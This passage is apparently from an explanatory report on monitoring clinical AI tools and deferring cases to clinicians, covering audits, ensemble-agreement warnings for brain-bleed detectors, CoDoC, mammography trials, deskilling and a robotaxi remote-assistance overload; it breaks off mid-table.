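
| Share of X-rays with disease | Lowest sensitivity consistent with no errors in 300 | Error-free readings needed to show 95% sensitivity |
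|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 3,000 |
| 10% | 95% | 270 |
| 20% | 98% | 120 |

When 1% of X-rays show disease, the tool signs off about 5,000 of every 10,000. A radiologist would have to read 3,000 of these to show that the tool finds at least 95% of the disease, which would use up much of the time the tool was meant to save. When 10% of X-rays show disease, 270 readings are enough.

An occasional miss does not justify switching the tool off. If 10% of X-rays show disease and the tool's sensitivity is 99%, an audit of 300 X-rays will find at least one miss about half the time. A hospital could instead suspend the tool after three or more misses in an audit. That rule would give a false alarm in about 3% of audits and detect a fall in sensitivity to 90% about 96% of the time. With frequent audits, these false alarms would add up.

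The sample also has to match the current mix of patients. Kore and colleagues give the example of a hospital that always audits 90 men and 10 women because that was once its usual mix. If the tool is right for 90% of men and 80% of women, the audit gives an accuracy of 89%. If the mix reverses, true accuracy falls to 81%, but the audit still gives 89%.

The readers should report each X-ray before they see the tool's answer. In the FAMOS study by Luis and colleagues, readers at each trust reviewed 180 randomly chosen X-rays, but they saw the AI's findings and only accepted or rejected them. By the tenth session, the estimated acceptance rate at one trust had risen to about 83%. Independent reports on the same X-rays could have shown whether the readers were right to agree with the AI more often.

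Each trust processed its own images and shared only summary results. New X-rays took an average of 20 seconds to appear on the monitoring dashboard. On past images from one trust, the control charts signalled a change for four findings across the two AI products, including more reports of a mass in the centre of the chest and fewer reports of calcium in the aorta.

The team could not compare these results with the other trust's because the platform kept raw monitoring data for only 30 days, and they tried to extract that trust's data after that. Some labels take longer than 30 days to arrive, so a hospital with the same limit could lose the monitoring data before it learned which answers were wrong. Luis and colleagues recommend longer retention and automatic archiving.

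## A brain-bleed detector checked by five other models

Several companies sell software to detect bleeding inside the skull on head CT scans. These products are closed, so a hospital receives "bleed" or "no bleed" but can't inspect the network or its training data, and some products don't give a score. Hospitals therefore can't use monitoring methods that rely on a tool's own features or probabilities.

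The hospital can instead compare the detector's answers with radiologists' finished reports. Rohren, Ahmadzade and colleagues, in *Post-deployment Monitoring of AI Performance in Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection by ChatGPT*, assessed ChatGPT-4 Turbo as an automated monitor for an Aidoc detector, using 332,809 head scans from 37 US radiology practices. But a finished report comes too late to warn the radiologist who is writing it. The report is also doubtful as a reference if the radiologist saw the tool's answer first, as *Multi-Site Real-World Performance of Commercial AI for Pulmonary and Incidental Pulmonary Embolism* (2026) acknowledges about tools that look for blood clots in the lungs.

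Researchers at Stanford University designed the Ensemble Monitoring Model (EMM) to warn radiologists that a brain-bleed detector may be wrong while they are still looking at the scan. Five other models read the same scan, and the number that agree with the detector indicates how much to trust its answer. Fang, Johnston and colleagues tested the method on 2,919 head scans, mainly with a commercial detector cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration (*Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, 2025).

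### From agreement to a warning

The team trained five neural networks, called submodels, to do the same job as the detector. The submodels differ in design but all learned from the same 18,370 head scans, which came from a public competition in 2019. Of these scans, 41% showed a bleed. The method needs only the detector's final answer, so it works with any closed product. However, a hospital would need a new set of labelled scans for each new task.

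The team set the cut-offs by measuring the detector's accuracy at each level of agreement and consulting expert radiologists. The team wanted the detector to be significantly more accurate than usual in the top group and significantly less accurate in the bottom one.

| Submodels that agree | Confidence if the detector reports a bleed | Confidence if it reports no bleed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Increased | Increased |
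| 3 or 4 | Similar | Similar |
| 1 or 2 | Decreased | Similar |
| 0 | Decreased | Decreased |

The radiologist sees these levels as green, yellow and red, according to Carey, in *Stanford AIDE lab proposes radiology AI safety monitoring model*. Green means that the radiologist can rely on the answer more than usual, and yellow calls for the usual degree of trust. Red is a form of deferral: the radiologist sets the answer aside and reads the scan in the conventional way. (Choosing which clinician should read such a scan is a separate problem, which the next section covers.)

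The rule for "no bleed" answers is stricter because the submodels often disagreed with these answers even when they were correct. A warning whenever at least one submodel disagreed would have caught 415 of the 532 bleeds that the detector missed (78%), but it would also have raised a false alarm on 697 of its 1,544 correct "no bleed" answers (45%).

### Accuracy by agreement level

The published counts imply a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 96% for the detector. They also show how much its accuracy depended on whether all five submodels agreed.

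| Detector's answer | Submodels | Scans | Detector correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bleed | All agree | 653 | 97% |
| Bleed | At least one disagrees | 190 | 79% |
| No bleed | All agree | 964 | 88% |
| No bleed | At least one disagrees | 1,112 | 63% |

Agreement is clearly informative, though 88% is not very reassuring for a green "no bleed" answer. The test set makes these answers look worse than they would in practice, because 45% of its scans showed a bleed. But the team apparently chose the cut-offs and measured the results on the same scans, so the cut-offs might separate good answers from bad ones less well on other scans.

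The submodels usually all agreed on large bleeds and clearly normal brains. They tended to disagree on small bleeds, and on calcium deposits or tumours that resemble blood. In scans without a bleed, agreement also depended on the patient's age, brain volume and head rotation.

Adding submodels improved error detection. One measure levelled off at four submodels, while another was still improving at five. More training data generally helped too, but with diminishing returns. When only 5% of scans showed a bleed, small submodels trained on 918 scans did best. Fang and colleagues suggest that the large submodels had adapted too closely to training data in which bleeds were common.

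The monitor's performance also differed by gender, age and race, according to a Stanford HAI brief. The brief gives no figures, but suggests that some groups were too rare in the training data or that the training and test patients differed. A hospital would need to check the cut-offs for each group, since full agreement among the submodels may be less reliable for patients from groups that were rare in the training data. Stanford HAI wants policymakers to consider requiring vendors to support this kind of monitoring.

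### What the warnings achieve in 1,000 scans

If 150 of 1,000 patients have a bleed, the detector would find 89 and miss 61 at the accuracy found in the test. It would also report a bleed in 32 of the 850 patients who don't have one.

The published results imply that about 14 of the 121 "bleed" answers would get a red warning, and that about ten of those 14 would be wrong. If the radiologist corrects those ten, the accuracy of "bleed" answers rises from 74% to 82%. About 24 of the 879 "no bleed" answers would also get a warning. Of these, 11 would be missed bleeds and 13 would be correct answers. Correcting the 11 missed bleeds raises the accuracy of "no bleed" answers only from 93% to 94%.

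The same calculation at three rates of bleeding gives these approximate results per 1,000 scans:

| Patients with a bleed | Wrong "bleed" answers caught | False alarms on "bleed" answers | Missed bleeds caught | False alarms on "no bleed" answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 8 | 9 | 23 | 11 |
| 15% | 10 | 4–5 | 11 | 13 |
| 5% | 11 | 1 | 4 | 14 |

As with the pneumonia and sepsis tools, positive answers become less reliable when the condition is rarer. In the first row, 13% of "bleed" answers are wrong, compared with 54% in the last, so a warning about a "bleed" answer is more likely to be justified. "No bleed" answers become more reliable, with accuracy rising from 85% to 98%, so there are fewer errors for warnings to catch and slightly more false alarms.

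Fang and colleagues judged the trade-off by comparing the relative gain in accuracy with the false-alarm rate. For "bleed" answers, the gain was 4.7% when 30% of patients had a bleed, 11% at 15% and 38% at 5%, with false-alarm rates below 1%. For "no bleed" answers, the gain clearly exceeded the false-alarm rate only at 30% (3.4% against 1.1%). At 15% the two were almost equal, and at 5% the gain was 0.41% and the false-alarm rate was 1.4%.

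The percentages are hard to compare directly because the false-alarm rates appear to be shares of all scans, while each gain is relative to the accuracy of one type of answer. At the highest rate of bleeding in the table, warnings about "bleed" answers produce slightly more false alarms than caught errors, so their advantage there is much smaller than it appears from the percentages.

The comparison also gives a missed bleed no more weight than an unnecessary second look. In the last row, a radiologist would have to look closely at 18 "no bleed" scans to find four missed bleeds, which many hospitals would probably accept. *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools* cites a study in which radiologists spent a median of 1 minute 14 seconds longer on scans that a detector had wrongly flagged. If each false alarm from the monitor took as long, the 14 false alarms would add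 about 17 minutes.

But the gains in the table are upper limits, because Fang and colleagues assumed that radiologists always read a flagged scan correctly. Radiologists also read the other scans, and would find some of the missed bleeds without a warning. The test did not measure how many more they would find with a warning.

A hospital also has to know which row describes its patients. Carey and Stanford Medicine's *New AI Monitoring Method Helps Convey When to Trust AI Predictions* link the 30% rate to emergency departments, as does one passage in the original study. Yet among the study's 8,935 Stanford scans, bleeds appeared in 35% of inpatients, 9% of outpatients and 7% of emergency patients. On those figures, an emergency department would be much closer to the last row, where warnings about "no bleed" answers find the fewest bleeds.

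### Whether the models make the same mistakes

The monitor can catch an error only if some submodels answer correctly. In 138 of the 2,919 scans, the detector was wrong and all five submodels agreed with it. Most of these scans showed extremely subtle bleeds or features that closely resembled a bleed, which radiologists also find hard to judge. Of the 138 errors, 117 were missed bleeds, and the radiologist would have seen a green signal for each one.

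The submodels tended to make errors on the same scans as the detector. All five found 81% of the bleeds that the detector found, but the published accuracy gains imply that all five found only about 19% of those it missed. These rates would be equal if the submodels' errors were independent of the detector's. All five also reported a bleed in 21 of the 60 scans that the detector wrongly flagged (35%), compared with under 2% of the other scans without a bleed.

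*Odds Law* (2026) gives a formula for how much such overlap reduces the value of a group of n models:

effective number of independent models = n / (1 + (n − 1)γ)

Here γ is the correlation between the errors of any two models. If γ is 0.5, five models are equivalent to 5 / 3, or about 1.7, independent ones, and adding more can't raise that number above two. The formula describes how much the share of correct votes varies by chance. If a particular kind of scan misleads most of the models, adding more models like them doesn't help with that scan.

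Some overlap is unavoidable because small bleeds are hard to see. *Real-world multimetric comparison of four commercial artificial intelligence solutions for intracranial hemorrhage* (2026) tested four products on 436 emergency scans from a hospital in Seoul. Each product missed between 17% and 35% of the small bleeds, and none missed a large one.

Shared training data can add to the problem. Kutlu, Çolak and Akbulut (2026), in *Convolutional, State-Space and Transformer Liver-Tumor Segmentation Models Trained on Hepatocellular Carcinoma*, trained three very different networks to outline liver tumours, using scans of the same 103 patients. On 133 patients from other sources, the networks largely failed on the same people, and averaging their outputs never beat the best network alone. Only 2% of the training patients had less than 5 mL of tumour, compared with 31% in the larger outside group.

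The five brain-bleed submodels have the same potential weakness because they were all trained on the same data, despite their different designs. Fang and colleagues also do not know whether the commercial detector was trained on the same public scans, though the licence forbids commercial use.

Models from different companies can share errors too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 language models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. If the same is true of medical imaging, agreement may become a weaker safeguard as detectors and submodels improve.

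Kim and colleagues also used some models to grade others. This method overestimated the accuracy of models less accurate than the grader, because it counted shared errors as correct, and underestimated the accuracy of better models. An update that made the bleed detector more accurate than its submodels could therefore increase the number of red warnings.

A majority vote would not solve the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but the votes did not show which one. The bleed monitor has a similar problem, because a lone dissenting submodel may have found a missed bleed but is more often wrong.

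Other evidence is more encouraging. Järlevi, Lindbom and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms*, ran three closed detectors on 3,902 emergency scans in Stockholm. Sensitivity ranged from 61% to 90%, and the products made different kinds of false reports. One product placed 85 of its 110 false marks on the fold of tissue between the halves of the brain or on a nearby vein, while the other two each placed seven there. Disagreement between products would expose many of those errors. But the study could not count bleeds missed by the radiologists and all three products, because nobody re-examined the 3,517 scans they had all called negative.

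### Using agreement as a monitor

Fang and colleagues suggest training future submodels on artificial scans with faint bleeds and features that look like bleeds. Real scans from other hospitals might also help, particularly if they include many small bleeds. A monitor for a different condition would need its own test of whether agreement between models is informative. In *CheXthought* (2026), three AI models disagreed with one another on chest X-rays about as often as radiologists did overall (34% and 32%), but the rates differed substantially for individual findings.

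A hospital could also chart the share of green, yellow and red signals over time to detect drift, but agreement could fall because the submodels have become less accurate while the detector works as before. If a change makes all six models miss the same bleeds, agreement may not fall.

A random audit of the scans with a green signal could still find those errors. In the example with 150 bleeds among 1,000 patients, all five submodels agree with about 462 "no bleed" answers, of which 13 are wrong. A radiologist would need to read, on average, about 35 of these scans to find one missed bleed.

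## Learning which scans to leave to clinicians

A brain scan should go from an AI bleed detector to a radiologist when the expected loss from the AI's errors exceeds the expected loss from the radiologist's errors plus the cost of the radiologist's time. A warning that the AI may be wrong doesn't by itself justify the handover, because it doesn't account for the radiologist's errors or time.

### The cost rule

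Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, write the rule for a fixed AI tool as a comparison of averages. The tool should hand over case x if

E[AI's error cost | x] − E[person's error cost | x] ≥ c

where E[… | x] is the average over cases that look like x, and c is the cost of asking the person.

The idea goes back to C. K. Chow, who worked out in 1970 when a classifier should withhold its answer. Chow's method, called the reject option, assigns a fixed penalty to each withheld answer, regardless of how well anyone handles the case afterward. In 2018, Madras and colleagues added the human's accuracy to the calculation and called the result learning to defer.

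In 2020, Mozannar and Sontag found a sound way to train a neural network to do this, which Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) explain in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*. The network has one output for each diagnosis and an extra one for deferral. Training raises the output for the correct diagnosis, and raises the deferral output whenever the expert got the case right. In use, the network defers if the deferral output is the highest. If using the expert's time carries no penalty and all errors are equally bad, the ideal network defers whenever the expert is at least as likely as the AI to be right.

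Suppose a tool reads 1,000 chest X-rays and reports its confidence in each answer. All errors are considered equally bad, and 100 readings by a radiologist are considered as undesirable as three errors. Under the rule, cases in a confidence band go to the radiologist if the AI's error rate in that band is at least three percentage points higher than the radiologist's.

| Tool's confidence | X-rays | AI error rate | Radiologist error rate | Decision |
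|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 95% | 600 | 2% | 3% | Keep |
| 85–95% | 200 | 10% | 4% | Hand over |
| 70–85% | 100 | 20% | 12% | Hand over |
| 50–70% | 100 | 40% | 38% | Keep |

The tool is least confident about the last 100 X-rays, but radiologists do little better on them. These X-rays may show faint or ambiguous signs that only another kind of test could resolve. The next table compares four ways of dividing the work, with reading time expressed as an equivalent number of errors.

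| X-rays that radiologists read | Errors | Cost of reading | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92 | 0 | 92 |
| All 1,000 | 76 | 30 | 106 |
| The 100 with the lowest confidence | 90 | 3 | 93 |
| The 300 in the two middle bands | 72 | 9 | 81 |

Sending only the least confident cases to radiologists is slightly worse than using no radiologists. If avoiding two errors is worth more than 100 readings, the last band should go to radiologists too. The top band should stay with the tool even if readings are free, because radiologists make more mistakes than the tool on those cases.

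Studies of selective prediction, where a tool may decline to answer, usually measure accuracy only on the cases the tool keeps. Declining the last band reduces the hospital's total errors by only two, but by this measure the error rate falls from 9.2% to 5.8%, because only the remaining 900 X-rays count.

Doku (2026, *The Confidence Gate Theorem*) proves that raising the confidence cut-off never lowers accuracy on the kept cases if and only if the tool is no more accurate in any confidence band than on the cases above it. The example meets this condition, but handing over the least confident band is still a mistake. The condition concerns only the tool's accuracy, so it can't show whether the fallback would do better.

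Some errors are usually more harmful than others, and weighting them by harm can change who should read a band of scans. Suppose a missed pneumonia is five times as harmful as a false alarm, and that in the third band the tool's 20 errors are all false alarms and the radiologists' 12 are all missed pneumonias. If a false alarm counts as 1, the tool's errors total 20 and the radiologists' total 60, so the tool should read the scans in that band.

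### How CoDoC finds the cases to hand over

Hospitals can't retrain a closed commercial product to add an output for deferral. A team mostly from Google therefore designed CoDoC (Complementarity-driven Deferral to Clinicians), a separate program that uses only the product's score (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022, *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*).

CoDoC needs a set of past cases, each with the AI's score, the clinician's opinion and the correct answer. It does not need the images or access to the AI's inner workings. The AI must not have trained on these cases, because its scores would look too accurate on familiar images.

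CoDoC first divides the past cases into four groups, according to whether the patient had the disease and whether the clinician thought so. It then estimates the distribution of the AI's scores within each group. It uses these four distributions to calculate, for any score, how often the clinicians were right about sick patients and about healthy ones. The AI's answer at that score depends only on its threshold.

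The last step compares the AI with the clinicians at every score. Suppose the past cases include 100 women with breast cancer and 9,900 without. In one range of scores, all above the threshold, there are 10 women with cancer and 200 without. The AI would recall all 210, whereas the clinicians recalled eight of the 10 and cleared 180 of the 200. Giving this range to the clinicians would lower sensitivity by 2 percentage points and raise specificity by 1.8. If the hospital weights sensitivity and specificity equally, the AI should keep the range. If it weights sensitivity at 40% and specificity at 60%, the weighted loss is 0.8 points and the weighted gain is 1.1, so the clinicians should take it.

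The deferral region consists of the scores at which clinicians do better than the AI. CoDoC's basic form does not account for clinicians' time, but a hospital can add a penalty for each case deferred to them.

Few past cases share exactly the same score, so CoDoC also uses cases with similar scores. It replaces each case with a small bump spread over neighbouring scores and adds up the bumps, a method called kernel density estimation. Wider bumps give smoother curves but can hide real differences, so the team tested several widths on separate cases to choose one.

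An older method skips the smoothing and searches for the cut-offs that work best on the past cases. With few cases, many cut-offs do equally well, so the choice between them is arbitrary. Dvijotham and colleagues found that this method and CoDoC gave nearly identical results with plenty of data, but CoDoC did better with fewer than 1,000 cases.

### Breast screening and tuberculosis

The main test used mammograms of 25,856 women from two English screening centres, taken between 2012 and 2015. CoDoC sent some mammograms to the usual two readers, with arbitration, and left the rest to the AI alone. Compared with human reading of every mammogram, Dvijotham and colleagues report 25% fewer false positives while detecting cancer at the same rate, and 66% less work for clinicians. Readings per woman fell from 2.1 to 0.7. The reported specificities, 96.1% for the readers and 96.9% for CoDoC, imply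 a smaller drop in false positives, about 20%.

CoDoC also left more of the scans from women over 70 to clinicians. The AI was much worse than the first reader at recognising healthy breasts in this group. CoDoC had no information about age, so the AI's scores alone must have reflected some of its difficulty with these scans.

These results come from simulations that reused opinions readers had formed during ordinary sessions. In those sessions, almost all the women were healthy, and the second reader could see the first reader's opinion. Under CoDoC, readers would see only the one-third of cases that the AI was less suited to, and might read them differently.

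In the tuberculosis test, CoDoC improved results for three of five commercial tools. The team used chest X-rays of 23,954 people at three centres in Dhaka, Bangladesh, where a suspicious X-ray leads to a laboratory test of the patient's sputum. For the three tools that benefited, specificity rose by 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points without a meaningful loss of sensitivity, and a radiologist had to read roughly one in every three or four X-rays.

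The other two tools were the most accurate, and deferral did not improve on them. The better one had a sensitivity of 92.8% and a specificity of 69.1%, compared with 89.4% and 62.4% for the radiologists. To check whether CoDoC was the problem, the team allowed it up to ten separate deferral regions, tuned on the test cases themselves. Even then, the result was hardly better than the tool alone, so no rule based on those two tools' scores could have gained much.

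The radiologists may still have caught some of the tools' mistakes. Suppose that, at a certain score, a tool is wrong on 20 of 100 X-rays and radiologists are wrong on 25, including eight that the tool also gets wrong. The radiologists would correct 12 of the tool's errors but add 17 of their own. CoDoC can't pick out those 12 because all 100 X-rays have the same score. A second signal, such as disagreement among several models, might help identify them.

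Running the same check on past cases would tell a hospital whether deferral could help before it assigned radiologists to the work.

### Leaving low-risk mammograms unread

A Spanish trial published in March 2026 tested a simpler rule on new patients. Elías-Cabot and colleagues used Transpara to score the mammograms of 31,301 women, as Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*. No radiologist read the mammograms it scored as low-risk, while two radiologists read each of the others with the AI's help. The trial had a paired design, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2026), so the same mammograms also went through ordinary double reading without AI.

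Radiologists' workload fell by 63.6%, close to the reduction simulated for CoDoC. Cancer detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women and the recall rate rose from 4.8% to 5.5%, which is seven extra recalls for each extra cancer detected. Because both rates rose by about 15%, the share of recalled women who had cancer stayed at about 13%.

Skipping a mammogram can't reveal a cancer, so the extra detection must have come from the AI's help with the mammograms that radiologists did read. Because the trial introduced skipping and AI help together, the benefit of the help may have hidden some harm from the skipping. The number of cancers in the skipped mammograms can't be determined from the overall detection rate. The gain depended on the type of scan. With ordinary digital mammography, detection rose by 1.6 per 1,000 and recalls by 1.3 percentage points, but with tomosynthesis, which takes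 X-rays from several angles, neither changed much.

In an earlier simulation, *Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening* used an AI score from 1 to 10 to choose which of 2,652 past examinations radiologists could skip. Skipping those with a score of 5 or less cut the reading workload by 47%, but the skipped examinations included 7% of those on which radiologists had correctly found cancer. Skipping only scores of 1 and 2 lowered that share to 1%, but cut the workload by just 17%.

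Sweden's MASAI trial avoided this choice by having at least one radiologist read every mammogram. Its AI sent low- and intermediate-risk mammograms to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, as *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes. Among almost 106,000 women, sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% with ordinary double reading, while specificity was 98.5% in both groups, according to HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026). There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a difference that could be due to chance.

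*Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the recall rate among the first 80,033 women in MASAI was 2.2% with AI and 2.0% without. The trial therefore supports using AI to decide how many people should read a mammogram, but provides no direct evidence about leaving a mammogram with no human reader.

### When the AI's accuracy shifts

A learned rule depends on error rates from past cases, and dataset shift can make those rates wrong. In the example with four bands, suppose a new X-ray machine raises the tool's error rate in the top band from 2% to 15%, while its confidence stays above 95%. The rule would still leave all 600 X-rays in that band to the tool, which would now make 90 errors instead of 12. Radiologists would make 18 errors on the same X-rays, and their time would count as another 18.

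Doku found a similar weakness in systems that predict film ratings. The number of past ratings was a good guide to which predictions to withhold when the uncertainty came from a lack of data. But when tastes had changed over time, it was no better than withholding predictions at random, because many old ratings produced high confidence in predictions based on preferences that no longer applied. Disagreement among several models was a better guide, but still imperfect.

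A rule that uses more information can react to some shifts. Zhan (2026), in *MPD2-Router*, built a router for glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve. The router decides whether to send a photograph of the retina to an expert and, if so, to which of 12. Besides the AI's output, it uses measures of image quality and of how unusual the image is, and it compares the AI's answer with an estimate based on the shape of the optic nerve head.

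The AI had been trained only on the REFUGE dataset. Zhan tested it, with and without the router, on new REFUGE images and two other datasets.

| Dataset | Accuracy of AI alone | Accuracy with router | Share of images the AI keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| REFUGE | 88.2% | 97.5% | 75.5% |
| CHAKSU | 73.2% | 95.8% | 50.9% |
| ORIGA | 49.1% | 92.6% | 20.2% |

As the AI's performance declined, the router sent more images to experts, which kept overall accuracy above 92%. But a clinic that had planned for 245 referrals per 1,000 patients, the REFUGE rate, would receive 798 at the ORIGA rate. The AI would save little work, and the experts might not have time for the extra cases (the next section describes such an overload).

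Limiting referrals lowered accuracy. Zhan trained versions of the router with different referral targets and tested each on the three datasets combined. Accuracy was 89.7% with a target of at most 25% and 94.2% with a target of 40%. Raising the target to 70% added only half a percentage point more.

A router that chooses among people can also overload the best of them. One rival method sent 88% of its referrals to a single expert. Zhan's training method penalises this kind of imbalance, and its busiest expert received 25%.

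The result for ORIGA calls for some caution. The router appears to have trained on images from more than one dataset, so ORIGA's images differed less from the router's training data than from the AI's. ORIGA also has no recorded decisions from its own experts, and the study used constructed labels to fill gaps in the experts' answers, so real doctors might not have reached 92.6%.

Handing over so many images may not have been the best response either. On ORIGA, the AI still flagged 93% of the eyes with glaucoma but cleared only 34% of the healthy ones. As with Mia in Grampian, a new threshold could have corrected many of the false alarms without taking any expert's time, provided the AI still tended to score eyes with glaucoma higher than healthy ones.

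The deferral rule can also be retuned on local cases. Dvijotham and colleagues moved their UK- and US-trained mammography AI to another American screening centre, where the AI's accuracy dropped, and retuned the rule on 8,783 local examinations, including 139 with cancer. CoDoC then had a specificity 3.2 percentage points higher than the centre's radiologists, at a similar sensitivity and with 55% fewer readings. They report that as few as 40 local cases were enough for some improvement. Someone still has to collect the correct answers and the clinicians' opinions for those cases, and the old rule stays in use until then.

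### When the clinician's accuracy changes

The rule also depends on the clinician's error rate, which most research on deferral treats as fixed. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists who read mammograms in workshops. Their specificity was 82.7% early in the morning and 71.7% late in the morning, which means they wrongly recalled over 60% more healthy women in the later period. A smaller change would alter a decision in the four-band example. If the radiologists' error rate in the 70–85% band rose from 12% to 18%, their advantage would shrink to two percentage points, and the tool should keep those X-rays until the radiologists had rested.

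Mou and colleagues built two deferral systems that account for changes in an expert's accuracy over time. One learns a separate rule for each point in a working session. The other tracks whether the expert was right on recently deferred cases. They tested both on chest X-rays with a simulated radiologist whose accuracy fell during each day and partly recovered after breaks. The average AUROC of the radiologist and the AI together rose from 0.79 with an ordinary deferral rule to 0.84 with either system.

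The team exaggerated the daily decline to make the methods easier to compare, so a real hospital should expect a smaller gain. The simulation also made the radiologist's accuracy depend only on the time of day, but tiredness may affect difficult cases more than easy ones.

In a separate test with small photographs of animals and vehicles, the team replayed the real answers of three people. The system with a memory raised accuracy by 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points over an ordinary rule, though the last gain could be due to chance. Most of the benefit came from the typical pattern of decline that the system had learned in training. Without feedback on the expert's answers, simulated accuracy fell by at most 0.36 points.

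Hospitals seldom get such feedback quickly, and they get it only from deferred cases. If the system stops deferring to a tired radiologist, it gets no evidence that the radiologist has recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest occasionally deferring a case to check. They also warn that records of each expert's accuracy could be used to monitor staff, and that giving more cases to the AI when people are tired reduces human oversight.

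### Whether people lose skill when they use AI

Regular use of an AI tool might lower a clinician's accuracy for longer than tiredness does. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

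Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy in late 2021 as part of a randomised trial. The centres then used the tool on some days and not on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done in about the three months before the tool was introduced with those done on AI-free days in the three months after. They excluded the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the introduction to give doctors time to get used to the tool.

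The detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 patients) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 27.6 years of experience on average.

The trial chose the AI days at random, but the comparison of periods before and after the tool's introduction could not be randomised, and the study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI. The patients in the second period were slightly younger, which makes adenomas less likely, but more of them were men, which raises the likelihood. Adjusting for age and sex left a clear difference, with the odds of finding an adenoma 31% lower after the tool's introduction. But the reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for 37% of patients.

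The doctors were also busier. The study's figures imply that eligible colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Some may have searched less carefully because they had less time. Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, who cautioned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

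It is also uncertain how much the missed adenomas mattered. The number of advanced adenomas, which are the most likely to become cancer, stayed at about six per 100 colonoscopies. That was only 40 to 50 in each period, too few to rule out a moderate change.

Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) replied in the journal with a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. They argue that when a tool takes over one part of the job, doctors may shift their attention to other parts. A doctor who relies on AI to spot polyps, for example, might put more effort into exposing the whole bowel wall. They consider this shift harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills that doctors need when the tool is off or wrong. Their argument is plausible, but the Polish study did not measure whether the doctors had improved at anything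 else.

In a letter, Levartovsky and Kopylov point to an eye-tracking study in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance when AI was on. They fear that doctors wait for the tool's marks instead of searching. If that habit persists, it could explain a drop in performance on days without AI.

Budzyń and colleagues answered that their study was meant to generate a hypothesis, and that only new trials could confirm it. They added that the existing trials, which had found that AI raises the detection rate by 8.1 percentage points on average, would exaggerate the tool's benefit if doctors in those trials had become so used to AI that they searched less well without it. However, the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* describes a study by Okumura and colleagues as a reassuring sign that doctors who use such tools may learn from them.

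If the Polish result is correct, it affects both deferral and switching a tool off. CoDoC estimates the clinician's accuracy from past opinions, which may predate the tool. In the four-band example, if the radiologists' error rate rose by six percentage points, no band would be worth handing to them. Following the rule would then give them even less practice, although they would have to read every X-ray if the tool failed.

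Van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular work or simulation with the AI off, and separate audits of performance with and without it. Alternating AI days and AI-free days, as the Polish centres did, provides figures for both without extra examinations. But a single centre would be slow to detect a problem. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, it would need about 820 colonoscopies without AI before the tool's introduction and another 820 after. The Polish centres averaged about 200 each in the period before the tool arrived, so one of them would need about a year to collect the first 820.

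## Robotaxis in the San Francisco blackout: the fallback is overwhelmed

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis there, had designed its cars to cross dark junctions, but also to request confirmation from a remote worker when in doubt. So many cars sent requests at once that answers came late, and cars stood waiting at junctions and blocked streets. Zhan's glaucoma study found a similar surge when unfamiliar images more than tripled the share of cases that went to experts.

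### How a car asks for help

A self-driving vehicle's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which it may drive itself, such as particular areas, types of road, speeds and weather. It resembles the written conditions of an input gate. Waymo describes its cars as Level 4, which means that inside this domain they handle all the driving and no human has to take over, as the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) explains. (The NTSB is the US National Transportation Safety Board.)

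A car can still meet a confusing scene inside its domain. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of traffic cones in an unusual pattern. The car sends a question, such as which lane the cones close, to a remote assistance agent. The agent can watch and rewind the car's camera feeds and see a 3D picture of what it has detected. The agent usually answers the question, but may suggest a path in harder cases. The car stays in control and can reject the advice.

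Waymo gave more detail in a letter to US Senator Edward Markey, whose office published it with other companies' replies, including Interiano (2026), *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information*. Agents answer in seconds on average, and the car settles most of its questions before an agent replies. The agent then returns to a shared pool to wait for a request from any car. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one agent for every 43 cars.

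A Waymo car treats a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and then go in turn. Sometimes it also sends an agent a request to confirm that it may proceed, and waits for the reply.

### The afternoon of 20 December

The times below come from two filings with the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services. One is Waymo (2026), and the other is *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which SFMTA wrote with the city's emergency services.

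| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 PM | The first traffic signals go dark |
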